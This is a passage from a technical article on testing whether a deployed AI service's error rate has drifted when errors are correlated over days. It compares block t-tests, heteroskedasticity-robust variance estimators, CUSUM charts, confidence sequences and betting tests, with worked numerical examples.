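Reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs a day for 182 days. The model has not drifted from its expected error rate of 4%, but the underlying rate varies around that figure from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The correlation between underlying rates is 0.9 for days one apart, 0.81 for days two apart, and so on.

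If the tester assumes that the 182,000 outputs are independent, the variance of the observed error rate is 0.0384/182,000 = 2.11×10⁻⁷, and its standard deviation is 0.046 percentage points. At a nominal 5% significance level, the acceptance range runs from 3.91% to 4.09%.

The true variance has two parts. In squared percentage points, the part from sampling is 0.0021, as before. The part from changes in the underlying rate is

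(0.5²/182)·(1 + 2·Σ (1 − i/182)·0.9^i),

where the sum runs over the lags i from 1 to 181 days. The second bracket comes to 18.0, which makes this part 0.0247. The total is 0.0268, and its square root is 0.164 percentage points.

The acceptance range extends 0.090 percentage points either side of 4%, or 0.55 true standard deviations. A normal variable falls more than 0.55 standard deviations from its mean 58% of the time, so the test rejects this unchanged model more often than it passes it.

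A rougher calculation confirms the result. For a very long history, the second bracket approaches (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19. Using 19 instead of 18.0 gives a standard deviation of 0.168 points and a false-alarm rate of 59%. The factor of 18 means the 182 days provide about as much information on the average underlying rate as ten independent days.

The assumed correlation matters a great deal, as the next table shows for 1,000 checks a day.

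| Underlying daily rate | Standard deviation of the 182-day average | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4% | 0.046 points | 5% |
| Varies, correlation 0 | 0.059 points | 13% |
| Varies, correlation 0.5 | 0.079 points | 25% |
| Varies, correlation 0.9 | 0.164 points | 58% |
| Varies, correlation 0.97 | 0.276 points | 74% |

Occasional faults can produce a correlation of about 0.9. Suppose a fault adds 1.67 percentage points to the error rate, lasts ten days on average and returns after an average of 90 good days. The underlying rate then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a day-to-day correlation of 0.89. If the long-run average is 4%, the rate on good days is 3.83%. About 12% of half-years would have no fault at all, and the two-sided test would nearly always reject them because the error rate was too low.

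An operator would not see a correlation of 0.9 in the recorded daily rates, because sampling noise hides much of it. With 1,000 checks a day the recorded rates have a correlation of 0.36, and with 100 checks only about 0.06, which is too small to detect reliably in 182 days. Checking more outputs raises the false-alarm rate, from 18% with 100 checks a day to 58% with 1,000 and 86% with 10,000. Extra checks narrow the acceptance range but do not reduce the variation from faults, just as adding borrowers does not average out a recession.

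The overlap correction does not solve the problem either. If the operator averages all 155 of the 28-day windows in the history, as a bank would, and ignores both kinds of correlation, the test gives false alarms 92% of the time. Correcting for overlap alone lowers this to 59%, about the same as for the plain average. Testing the plain average with the variance floor for error probabilities between 0.1% and 50% raises the false-alarm rate from 58% to 69%.

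### What the alarms still mean

With positive dependence, the test remains strict. If the true long-run error rate rose to 4.2%, the test in the example would miss the change 21% of the time. A test with the correct standard deviation would accept rates from 3.68% to 4.32% and miss the change 77% of the time.

But when errors are dependent, an alarm is weaker evidence of drift than the 5% level implies. Suppose one model in ten has drifted to an error rate of 4.2% and the others are still at 4%. If errors were independent, 69% of the alarms would come from models that had drifted, but with the dependence in the example, only 13% would. That is only slightly more than the 10% of all models that have drifted, so an alarm alone would give an operator very little information about whether a model had drifted.

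Some of these false alarms reflect a real but temporary rise in errors. If a fault lasted three weeks, users got more wrong answers over those six months, and the operator may want to know that. The alarm is false only as evidence that the long-run error rate has changed, so it would be a poor reason to retrain or replace a model whose fault the developer has already repaired.

Negative dependence, where one error makes the next less likely, can make the test too lax. Suppose every error triggers extra supervision that keeps the next 12 answers right, and reviewers check every answer. If the long-run error rate is 4%, errors are on average 25 answers apart, but they are spaced much more evenly than independent errors would be. The variance of a long average is then only 26% of what it would be under independence, so an acceptance range that assumes independence is about twice as wide as it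 should be. With 182,000 answers, a model whose error rate had risen to 4.09% would pass about half the time, although that is almost four true standard deviations above 4%. Checking a small random sample would remove most of this effect, because the sampled answers would rarely be close together. A tendency for bad days to follow good ones doesn't have the same effect, because the daily swings may cancel out over a long history but the ordinary sampling variance remains.

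## Estimating the variance from a few independent windows

In the 182-day example, the test gave false alarms 58% of the time because it calculated the variance as if errors were independent. An operator can instead estimate the variance from the recorded daily rates. The faults that make a six-month average uncertain also keep the daily rates high for days at a time, so their effect is visible in the data.

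Let γ_j be the covariance between the error rates recorded j days apart. The long-run variance is

Ω = γ_0 + 2·(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …),

and an average over T days has a variance of roughly Ω/T. Wosnitza's formula for monthly default counts contains the same quantity. In the example, γ_0 is 0.634 squared percentage points, of which 0.25 comes from changes in the underlying rate and 0.384 from checking only 1,000 outputs a day. The covariances add another 4.5, so they make up 88% of the total of 5.13.

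The tester can't estimate the variance by adding up the sample covariances at every lag, because the deviations from the sample average sum to zero, which makes that total exactly zero. The tester has to drop some of the distant lags or give less weight to them.

Measuring only the correlation between neighbouring days and extrapolating from it is also risky. In the example, that recorded correlation is only 0.36. If the tester assumes that the correlation falls to 0.36², 0.36³ and so on at longer lags, Ω comes out at 1.33 instead of 5.13, and the test still gives false alarms about 31% of the time.

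### Weighted sums of autocovariances

The usual estimator comes from Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*. It needs only the daily rates and a cut-off S:

Ω̂ = γ̂_0 + 2·Σ (1 − j/S)·γ̂_j,

where the sum runs over the lags j from 1 to S − 1 and γ̂_j is the sample covariance. The weights fall in a straight line to zero, which guarantees that the estimate is never negative. The tester divides the gap between the observed and expected rates by √(Ω̂/T) and rejects if the result is beyond ±1.96.

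The weak point is the choice of S. A common textbook rule sets S to 0.75·T^(1/3), which rounds up to 5 for 182 days, so pairs of rates five or more days apart add nothing to the estimate. In the example, the estimate then averages about 1.3, a quarter of the true value, and the false-alarm rate is about 32%.

Simulations in *HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) show the same problem at milder levels of dependence. With 200 observations, a nominal 5% test of a regression coefficient rejected a true hypothesis 8.8% of the time at a correlation of 0.3, 11.4% at 0.5 and 18.0% at 0.7. A test of a plain average, which is closer to a calibration test, rejected a true hypothesis nearly 14% of the time at 0.7.

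The rule does even worse on rolling-window rates, so daily rates are the safer input. If an operator recalculates 28-day rates every day, overlap alone creates correlation between rates up to 27 days apart, and a cut-off of 5 days misses most of it. The actuarial paper *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data* calls the Newey–West method the most common choice in practice for overlapping financial data, but cites two simulation studies in which another estimator had a much better false-alarm rate.

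### Critical values that allow for a noisy estimate

A larger S captures more of the dependence, but the estimate rests on less independent information and so varies more from one history to the next. The critical value of 1.96 does not account for that variation. Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) treat S as a fixed share of the history and work out the distribution of the test statistic for each share, which gives a critical value that rises with S. In their simulations, this distribution was more accurate than the normal curve, though false alarms still became more frequent as serial correlation grew. A large S reduced both false alarms and power.

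Lazarus and colleagues weigh this trade-off by penalising both excess false alarms and lost power, with 90% of the weight on excess false alarms. Their resulting rule is S = 1.3·√T, which gives 18 for 182 days. With the wider critical values, the false-alarm rates in their regression simulations fell to 6.7%, 7.9% and 10.8%.

Those critical values need special tables or software. A second method in the same paper uses the ordinary t-distribution. It compares the daily rates with ν slow cosine waves that span the whole history:

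Λ_j = √(2/T)·Σ (x_t − x̄)·cos(πj(t − ½)/T),

Ω̂ = (Λ_1² + … + Λ_ν²)/ν,

where x_t is the rate on day t and x̄ is the average. If the rates stay high for weeks, they line up with the slow waves and make the Λ² terms large. Each wave supplies one roughly independent estimate of Ω, so the critical value comes from the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The recommended number of waves is 0.4·T^(2/3), rounded down. For 182 days that is 12, and the critical value is 2.18.

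The cosine method had false-alarm rates of 6.2%, 7.1% and 9.7% in the regression simulations. Lazarus and colleagues also simulated tests of an average, using data modelled on 207 quarterly US economic series. For 95% of the series, the cosine test rejected a true hypothesis at most about 6% of the time, compared with 16% for the textbook rule. *New package on SSC*, an announcement on a forum for users of the statistics program Stata, describes a package that uses the cosine method by default.

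Lazarus and colleagues designed both rules for correlations up to 0.7, but the example is outside that range. With 12 waves, the test gives false alarms about 13% of the time. The fastest wave repeats every 30 days, which is too fast to capture the full effect of faults that last ten days or more. Using only the six slowest waves, with a critical value of 2.45, lowers the false-alarm rate to about 8%. An operator who looks only at the recorded correlation of 0.36 would have no reason to make that change.

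### A t-test on block averages

*t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2010) offers a simpler method. The tester cuts the history into q consecutive blocks, calculates the error rate in each, and treats the q rates as independent measurements:

t = (x̄ − μ)/(s/√q),

where x̄ is now the average of the block rates, s is their standard deviation and μ is the expected rate. The critical value comes from the t-distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom.

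If six 28-day blocks have error rates of 4.1%, 3.7%, 4.6%, 4.3%, 3.9% and 4.5%, their average is 4.18% and their standard deviation s is 0.35 percentage points. With an expected rate of 4%, t is 0.18/0.142 = 1.29. This is below the critical value of 2.57, so the model passes. A test that assumed 168,000 independent outputs would divide the same gap by 0.048, giving 3.8 standard deviations, and reject the model.

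The blocks need not be equally precise. Ibragimov and Müller rely on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely, which shows that unequal variances can only lower the false-alarm rate of a two-sided 5% t-test on independent normal values. An operator can therefore check fewer outputs over a holiday without invalidating the test. For one-sided 5% tests, the guarantee holds only for up to 14 blocks.

Correlation between blocks raises the false-alarm rate, although a test with few blocks tolerates a little of it. With four blocks of equal variance, the rate exceeds 7.5% only when the correlation between neighbouring blocks exceeds 0.18. Ibragimov and Müller also simulated regressions with 128 observations and serially correlated explanatory variables and disturbances. These are some of their false-alarm rates for nominal 5% tests.

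| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 4.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 8 blocks | 4.6% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 16 blocks | 4.9% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Newey–West weights over the whole history, wider critical values | 7.0% | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| Weighted autocovariances, automatic cut-off, normal critical values | 10.4% | 28.9% | 37.8% |

The block method performs worse for an operator who tests an average than these results suggest. Ibragimov and Müller explain that strong correlation in these regressions also made the blocks very unequal in precision, which partly offset the correlation's effect on the false-alarm rate. An average of daily error rates has no explanatory variables, so there is little of this offset. In simulated tests of an average with 100 observations, where each shock affected 11 consecutive observations, the false-alarm rate was 5.0%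 with four blocks, 6.7% with eight and 12.1% with 16.

The tester has to choose the blocks before looking at the results. Ibragimov and Müller show that a method that gains power by using the data to choose a larger number of blocks cannot remain valid under every kind of dependence that the smaller number allows. Where the blocks begin can also affect the result. Herault and Jenkins (2025) describe a related complication, "grouping variability", in *The t-statistic approach to inference for inequality indices*.

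### Six blocks in the 182-day example

Six 28-day blocks cover 168 of the 182 days, and the operator drops the first 14. The variance of one block's error rate, in squared percentage points, has a sampling part of 384/28,000 = 0.0137 and a part from changes in the underlying rate:

(0.5²/28)·(1 + 2·Σ (1 − i/28)·0.9^i) = 0.1152,

where i runs from 1 to 27. The total is 0.1290, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points. A fault that runs across the end of a block affects both sides, so neighbouring blocks have a covariance of

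(0.5²/28²)·0.9·((1 − 0.9^28)/0.1)² = 0.0258,

or a correlation of 0.20. Blocks further apart are almost uncorrelated.

This correlation raises the true variance of the six-block average from 0.0215 to 0.0290. It also makes the blocks more alike, so the estimate s²/6 averages only 0.0200. The true standard deviation is therefore about 1.2 times the estimated one, and the critical value of 2.57 works like one of 2.14. A t-statistic with five degrees of freedom exceeds 2.14 in absolute value about 8.5% of the time. An exact calculation with all the correlations between blocks gives a rejection rate of 8.7%, compared with 58% when the tester assumes independence.

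The remaining drawback is reduced power. A test with a known variance and a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 2.80 standard deviations (1.96 + 0.84). If errors were independent, the standard deviation of the 182-day average would be 0.046 percentage points, so this test could detect a drift of 0.13 points with 80% power. For the six-block test to have the same power, the drift must be 0.52 points, a rise from 4% to about 4.5%.

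Most of that loss comes from the faults themselves, since even a tester who knew the true standard deviation of 0.164 points would need a drift of 0.46 points. The block test comes close to that figure partly because it rejects too often. Raising its critical value to about 3.1 would cut false alarms to 5% but raise the detectable drift to about 0.6 points.

The operator could also divide the same 168 days differently.

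| Blocks | Critical value | 95% interval for the variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Correlation between neighbours | False alarms | Smallest drift found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 56 days | 4.30 | 0.27 to 39 | 0.09 | 6% | 0.89 points |
| 6 of 28 days | 2.57 | 0.39 to 6.0 | 0.20 | 9% | 0.52 points |
| 12 of 14 days | 2.20 | 0.50 to 2.9 | 0.36 | 15% | 0.41 points |

The intervals assume that the blocks are independent and normally distributed. With six blocks, the true variance could be six times the estimate or less than half of it, which is why the critical value is so large. With twelve blocks, the test rejects too easily, and only for that reason seems to detect smaller drifts. With three, the false alarm rate stays near 5%, but the test misses almost every rise to a rate below 4.9%.

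Banks have the same difficulty. With eight annual default rates and the 40% persistence that Casellina and colleagues found, a t-test that treats each year as an independent block gives false alarms about 17% of the time. Two-year blocks would be less correlated, but there would be only four of them, which raises the critical value to 3.18.

All these figures assume that the block averages are roughly normal, and rare faults break that assumption. In the earlier example of occasional ten-day faults, about 14% of 168-day histories contain no fault. Their six block rates all lie close to the good-day rate of 3.83%, so s is small and doesn't include the effect of faults that did not occur. The test therefore rejects the correct long-run rate of 4% in about 80% of these histories, which is enough by itself to bring the overall false-alarm rate to 11%.

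Block averages can also be used to check whether errors are independent. Ibragimov and Müller suggest comparing the spread of the block averages with the spread a variance formula predicts. For six blocks, if the formula is correct, the sum of squared deviations divided by the predicted variance should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which exceeds 11.1 only 5% of the time. In the example, the variance would be 0.0137 under independence, but the block variance averages 0.1200, so this check detects the dependence about 93% of the time. With only 100 outputs a day, that would fall to less than 30%.

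### Why more checks per day hardly help

With 1,000 checks a day, sampling error accounts for only 8% of the variance of the 182-day average, so more checks could reduce that variance by at most 8%.

For a tester who knows the variance, the smallest drift detectable with 80% power is 0.60 points with 100 checks a day, 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.44 with 10,000. No number of daily checks would bring it below 0.44. Spreading the same checks over a longer period would help far more. The 182,000 checks in the example, spread over five years at 100 a day, could detect a drift of 0.19 points. Few operators can wait that long, and the model would probably have changed several times by then.

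### Substitutes for a longer history

Parallel streams can supply independent information without a longer wait. Suppose an operator runs the model for four customers on separate infrastructure, checks 1,000 outputs a day for each, and averages the four error rates. The detectable drift falls from 0.46 to 0.23 points if the customers' faults are independent, to 0.35 if their underlying error rates have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.44 if all four share every fault.

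With more streams, the operator can use them as the blocks. Each stream's average over the whole history becomes one value in the t-test, so correlation over time within a stream no longer matters. Ibragimov and Müller simulated this with ten units observed over 50 periods, and the false-alarm rate stayed between 3.8% and 5.3% even when each unit's data were strongly correlated over time. But the streams must be independent. If ten stream averages have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms about half the time.

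An operator can test whether one version of the model is worse than another by running both on the same days. If the same faults raise both error rates equally, they cancel out of the difference. With 1,000 checks a day for each version, a t-test on six block differences could detect a gap of about 0.24 percentage points. The comparison cannot detect a drift from 4% that both versions share. Ibragimov and Müller (2016), in *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters*, extend their method to comparisons between separate treated and control groups.

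Running a fixed set of test inputs every day removes the effect of changes in what users ask, but not the effect of a fault in the servers that handle both the test inputs and users' requests. Sending the test inputs directly to the model would avoid faults in the product built around it, but the results would then describe the model and not the service that users receive.

The operator could also borrow a variance estimate from a similar system with a longer record. Three years of data contain 39 blocks of 28 days, which lowers the critical value to 2.02. But the systems may differ. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the borrowed one, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 19% of the time. The borrowed record may also be too short, which biases the estimate downwards, as in the default histories of Frei and Wunsch. The six-block estimate averages 31% below the true variance.

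When none of these is available, the operator can report the result across a stated range of dependence, as Casellina and colleagues did with asset correlations. Suppose the observed rate over 182 days is 4.3%. In the table, the day-to-day standard deviation of the underlying rate stays at 0.5 points, and only the duration of disturbances varies.

| Assumed daily correlation | Time for a disturbance to fade to about a third | Standard deviation of the average | p-value for an expected rate of 4% |
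|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than a day | 0.059 points | Below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.079 points | Below 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 days | 0.164 points | 0.07 |
| 0.97 | 33 days | 0.276 points | 0.28 |

The test rejects at the 5% level if the correlation is below about 0.88, which corresponds to disturbances that fade over about eight days. An operator may find it easier to estimate how long faults usually last than to estimate the correlation, since incident records show when past faults began and ended. A figure of 4.3% is good evidence of drift if those faults took two or three days to repair, but it could easily come from an unchanged model if they took three weeks.

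## Reading the result every day or week

The false-alarm rates so far are for a single reading of the test. A bank may read its backtest once a year, but an operator with a dashboard sees a new result every day. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

Overlapping windows lower this figure a little. Successive weekly readings of a 28-day error rate share three quarters of their data. With this overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 readings is roughly 80% if errors are independent. Overlap bunches the false alarms together but leaves their average number at 2.6 a year (52 × 0.05).

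Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) measured this bunching in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*. They simulated 100 independent normal values with a mean of zero and tested the mean after every value from the 20th on, using all the values so far. At least one of the 81 tests wrongly rejected in 23% of 10,000 simulations, compared with 98.4% for 81 independent tests. There were 4.1 rejections per simulation on average, so simulations with any rejections averaged about 18. An operator could easily mistake the repeated alarms from one unlucky stretch for separate pieces of evidence.

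Dividing the 5% among the readings keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. For 52 weekly readings, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.30, which is stricter than necessary because the correction doesn't account for the overlap between windows. Omitting the correction is worse, as Heinrichs showed by simulating a model with constant accuracy and repeating a t-test on a rolling window of 40 measurements up to 160 times. The uncorrected test gave a false alarm in about 80% of the simulated histories.

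### How a long window delays detection

A sudden change enters a rolling average one day at a time. If the error rate jumps from 4% to 6%, a 28-day average rises by only 0.07 percentage points a day. In the 182-day example, with its ordinary faults, the 28-day average has a standard deviation of 0.36 points, so a test of a single reading at the 5% level rejects when the average is above 4.70%. The average takes about ten days after the jump to reach that threshold.

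The best window length depends on the size of the jump. A seven-day average rises four times as fast as the 28-day average and crosses its threshold on the fourth day, although its larger standard deviation, 0.50 points, raises that threshold to 4.99%. For a smaller jump, to 4.8%, the 28-day average crosses its threshold after about 25 days, while the seven-day average usually stays below its own.

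With a long window, a brief fault also affects the average for weeks after it ends. Suppose the error rate is 3.9% on ordinary days and a fault raises it to 10% for three days. The 28-day average rises to 4.55% and stays there for almost four weeks. If the operator sets the threshold at 4.23%, which assumes independent errors, this one fault causes alarms on 28 successive days.

### Cumulative-sum charts

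A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart has no fixed window. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the chart should detect quickly. After each checked answer, the score changes to

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + L_k),

where L_k is ln(p₁/p₀) for an error and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a correct answer. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit h.

With p₀ = 4% and p₁ = 6%, an error adds 0.405 and a correct answer subtracts 0.021. The score tends to rise when the error rate is above 4.9% and to fall when it is lower. Because the score never drops below zero, a long period with few errors does not delay detection of a later rise. If errors are independent, a limit of 7 gives a false alarm about once in 300,000 answers, or every ten months at 1,000 checked answers a day. The chart detects a rise to 6% after roughly 1,400 answers, or less than two days.

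The guarantee applies to the average time between false alarms. It does not limit the chance of ever having one, and a chart that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm.

Hospitals use the same method to monitor failed treatments. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version in which each patient has their own expected probability of failure. An AI operator could likewise set a higher expected error rate for harder types of task, so that it does not mistake a change in what users ask for a decline in the model's performance.

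*Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (Mousavi and Reynolds, 2008) studies monitoring when one error makes the next more likely. In its model, the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous outcome was an error. The table shows a standard chart for p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 2.5% when the long-run error rate stays at 1%.

| Correlation between neighbouring outcomes | Chance of an error straight after an error | Average observations per false alarm |
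|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 18,465 |
| 0.2 | 20.8% | 6,988 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 2,271 |

Raising the limit restores the intended interval between false alarms but slows detection. Mousavi and Reynolds instead change the steps, so that each depends on the previous outcome as well as the current one. For p₀ = 4%, p₁ = 6% and a correlation of 0.2, their formulas give these steps:

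- error after a correct answer: +0.405
- error after an error: +0.067
- correct answer after a correct answer: −0.017
- correct answer after an error: −0.021

The second error in a run counts a sixth as much as the first, because it was likely to follow anyway. Mousavi and Reynolds compared charts with p₀ = 1%, a correlation of 0.2 and a false alarm about every 16,900 observations. When the error rate rose to 2%, the new chart detected the change after 897 observations on average, the standard chart with a raised limit after 1,115, and a chart that counted errors in batches of 100 after 2,476. When the rate rose to 50%, the standard chart was faster, taking 13 observations compared with 18 for the new chart.

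This model suits errors that follow one another directly, as in a single conversation, but it is a poor fit for faults that last for days. In the 182-day example, the correlation between two answers from the same day is only 0.00065, but it extends over thousands of answers. In the Markov model, a correlation that small vanishes after one or two answers. The operator would have to set the limit by simulating plausible histories of faults. Mousavi and Reynolds also assume that the correlation is known and stays the same when the error rate changes.

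### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned reading. A confidence sequence gives an interval at each reading, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the operator can check the result as often as desired and stop at any time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use one to monitor the running risk, the average of the expected errors since monitoring began. They calculate

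1. an upper bound on the error rate before release, from a labelled sample
2. a lower bound on the running risk, updated with each new outcome.

The test raises an alarm if the second bound exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Unlike the bank test, this method allows for uncertainty in the expected rate.

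In one simulation, a pre-release sample of 1,000 cases put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance added another 5 points. A service with an expected error rate of 4% would need a larger sample and a smaller tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested whether the error rate of a network that reads handwritten digits had risen by more than ten points. Over 50 runs, shifting the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm. A person would barely notice the shift, and blurring raised the error rate less even though it looked worse.

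The distribution of the data may change over time, but the outcomes must be independent. A fault that affects many answers at once breaks that assumption.

### Betting against a maximum error probability

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, drop the assumption of independence. Their null hypothesis is that the probability of an error, given everything observed so far, never exceeds a cap ε. The test works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that errors will be more frequent than that. After t answers the wealth is

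M_t = Π (1 + λ_i(z_i − ε)),

where z_i is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the product runs over all the answers so far. The bet λ_i must lie between 0 and 1/ε and may depend only on earlier answers.

If the null hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the expected wealth never rises. Ville's inequality then gives at most a 5% chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most that chance of a false alarm, however often they look.

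With ε = 4% and λ = 0.52, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.979. The logarithms of these factors, 0.405 and −0.021, are the steps of the CUSUM chart above. If the error rate is 6% from the start, the wealth reaches 20 after about 660 answers. But unlike the CUSUM score, the wealth can keep falling. If the error rate were exactly 4% for 30 days, with this fixed bet and 1,000 checks a day, and then rose to 6%, the wealth would take 26 days to return to its starting value.

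Timans and colleagues reduce these losses by adjusting the bet and betting nothing while the average of earlier errors is at or below the cap. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, starting a new test at regular intervals and keeping the old ones running. If an operator starts one every morning and wants at most one false alarm a year on average, each test needs a threshold of 365 instead of 20. With the fixed bet above, a new test then takes about 1,300 answers to detect a rise to 6%, whatever happened earlier.

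In one experiment, Timans and colleagues monitored software that flags unfamiliar images, while the share of such images grew in steps. They tried about 100 cut-offs for flagging an image, with a cap of 10% and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Comparing the running average with the cap detected a violation after 408 steps on average, but gave false alarms for 14% of the cut-offs. The betting test took 563 steps and an older betting method took 807, and neither gave false alarms. Timans and colleagues drew each image independently, so the experiment did not test the method on clustered errors.

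A betting test needs individual outcomes. The monitor that Han and colleagues studied used the same inequality, but it raised alarms in almost every simulated history when successive scores shared outcomes. Putting daily readings of a 28-day error rate into the wealth formula would risk the same problem, because today's rate can mostly be predicted from yesterday's.

### A three-day fault with no lasting drift

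A betting test's guarantee holds under any dependence, but serial dependence remains a problem because the null hypothesis requires the chance of each error, given what came before, to be at most 4%. If a model's long-run error rate is exactly 4%, these conditional probabilities average 4%, so if they vary at all, some must exceed 4%. Such a model can satisfy the hypothesis only if every answer has a 4% chance of error whatever came before, which makes its yes/no outcomes independent.

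The test's guarantee therefore does not cover a calibrated model whose errors cluster. It covers clustered errors only if the error rate stays below the cap even during bad spells, which requires a lower average rate.

The model with 3.9% errors on ordinary days and 10% during a three-day fault has a long-run error rate of 4.0% if such a fault occurs once every 180 days. A test of a 4% cap that starts on the first morning of the fault reaches the threshold of 365 after about 270 answers. The alarm is correct because the error probability is above 4% that day, but concluding that the long-run rate had changed would be a mistake.

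If the cap were 10%, the fault would no longer violate the hypothesis, but neither would a permanent rise from 4% to 6%.

A single test with the fixed bet, started at launch, remains valid but misses the fault if more than about two weeks of ordinary operation come before it. By then the losses are so large that three bad days cannot raise the wealth to 20.

A confidence sequence can be used to answer a question between these two. Timans and colleagues note that if a forecaster always gives the correct conditional probability, the forecasting errors average out to zero over time. This holds under any dependence, so bounds of the kind used by Podkopaev and Ramdas can also cover the running average of the conditional error probabilities. A short fault then raises this average less the longer the model has been running. The average is 5.4% if the fault ends on day 12 and 4.1% if it ends on day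 100. With a tolerance of half a percentage point above 4%, a fault that ends after about day 30 does not violate the hypothesis.

But the running average covers only the period so far, so it can differ from the long-run rate by chance. In the 182-day example, a confidence sequence tuned for that length would extend about 0.14 percentage points either side of the observed rate, compared with 0.09 for an interval read only once. The observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.164 points around the long-run rate, so on day 182 alone the confidence sequence would exclude an unchanged long-run rate of 4% about 40% of the time. It can therefore show that users have received more errors than promised, but not that the model will keep exceeding the promised rate.

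### Heinrichs's test for relevant deviations

Heinrichs does allow for the long-run variance. The test raises an alarm only when the gap between current and expected accuracy exceeds the tolerance Δ plus a margin for noise. This margin grows with the estimated long-run variance and the length of monitoring. As measurements become more frequent, the chance of any false alarm over the whole period falls to the chosen level or below.

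The proof requires the true quality to change smoothly and the effect of a random disturbance to fade at least exponentially fast. Heinrichs ran 1,000 simulations for each of several patterns, including a sudden drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%, which breaks the smoothness assumption. The method still worked in that case, and it kept false alarms below 5% when accuracy was constant. Heinrichs found CUSUM methods preferable for detecting any change at all (Δ = 0).

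Slow faults would be a harder test of the variance estimator than the dependence in those simulations. The estimator compares the totals of neighbouring blocks of measurements, and the block length is proportional to the cube root of the number of measurements in one time step. With daily measurements and a monthly time step, that suggests blocks of about three days. In the 182-day example, a disturbance usually lasts longer than that and raises both totals, so most of it cancels out. The estimate would average about a tenth of the true long-run variance, so the margin would be about a third of the right width.

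Heinrichs's model treats such a disturbance as a change in quality rather than noise, so a ten-day fault bigger than the tolerance is a relevant deviation and an alarm is correct. Like the betting test, this method tests whether the monitored model is performing badly now, but the tolerance lets the operator ignore small faults.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

These methods require labels showing which answers were wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model's predictions of where the first will make large errors. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for these predictions, then applies a confidence sequence to the share of cases above it.

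The second model can be useful even if it predicts errors quite poorly. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, yet it caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. In simulated use after a shift, usually less than 25% of its flags were false alarms, though the figure sometimes reached 40%.

The guarantee assumes that observations are independent and that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the second assumption in realistic settings. But the second model uses only the inputs. If a search tool breaks while users keep asking the same questions, the inputs stay the same, so the monitor cannot detect the failure.

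Recent work tries to use a small number of labels more efficiently. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) requests labels for a selection of recent outputs, calculates an upper bound on the error rate in the latest window, and switches to a safe fallback if the bound is too high. A shortage of labels raises the bound and makes a switch more likely, so keeping the model in use requires evidence that its error rate is low enough, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas wait for evidence of harm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) also uses a limited number of labels, and aims to keep the detection delay short while controlling false alarms.

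### Sequential tests in banking

A betting test suits value-at-risk models better than some other bank models. Value-at-risk is a forecast of a loss that a portfolio should exceed on, say, 1% of days. The bank updates the forecast daily, so that probability should be right given everything known the evening before, which is the kind of hypothesis a betting test needs. If losses actually exceed the forecast on 3% of days, and the tester bets on that rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about 230 trading days.

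One-year default rates are less suitable for betting tests. A new quarterly window opens before the previous three have closed, so the tester cannot settle one bet before placing the next. Using separate years avoids this but allows only one bet a year. Because a long-run PD is not adjusted for the state of the economy, a betting test could also reject a correct PD in a recession.

AI operators can settle bets quickly, as traders can, but an expected error rate of 4% is usually a long-run figure, like a probability of default (PD). They can use the betting method to detect faults, but not to replace the calibration test.

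### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault now? | CUSUM chart, or a new betting test each day, applied to individual outcomes | The error probability has probably risen above the acceptable level, perhaps only briefly |
| Has a rise lasted? | Fresh data collected after ordinary faults would have faded | The rise has outlasted the usual faults |
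| Has the long-run rate changed since the last audit? | Block t-test on dates fixed in advance | The difference is large compared with the variation between blocks |

In the 182-day example, about a tenth of an ordinary disturbance remains after 22 days. An operator could look for a fault as soon as an alarm occurs, wait those 22 days, and then measure the error rate over a new 28-day block, which would end 50 days after the first alarm. The error rate over that block has a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points, which gives about an 80% chance of confirming a lasting rise from 4% to 5%.

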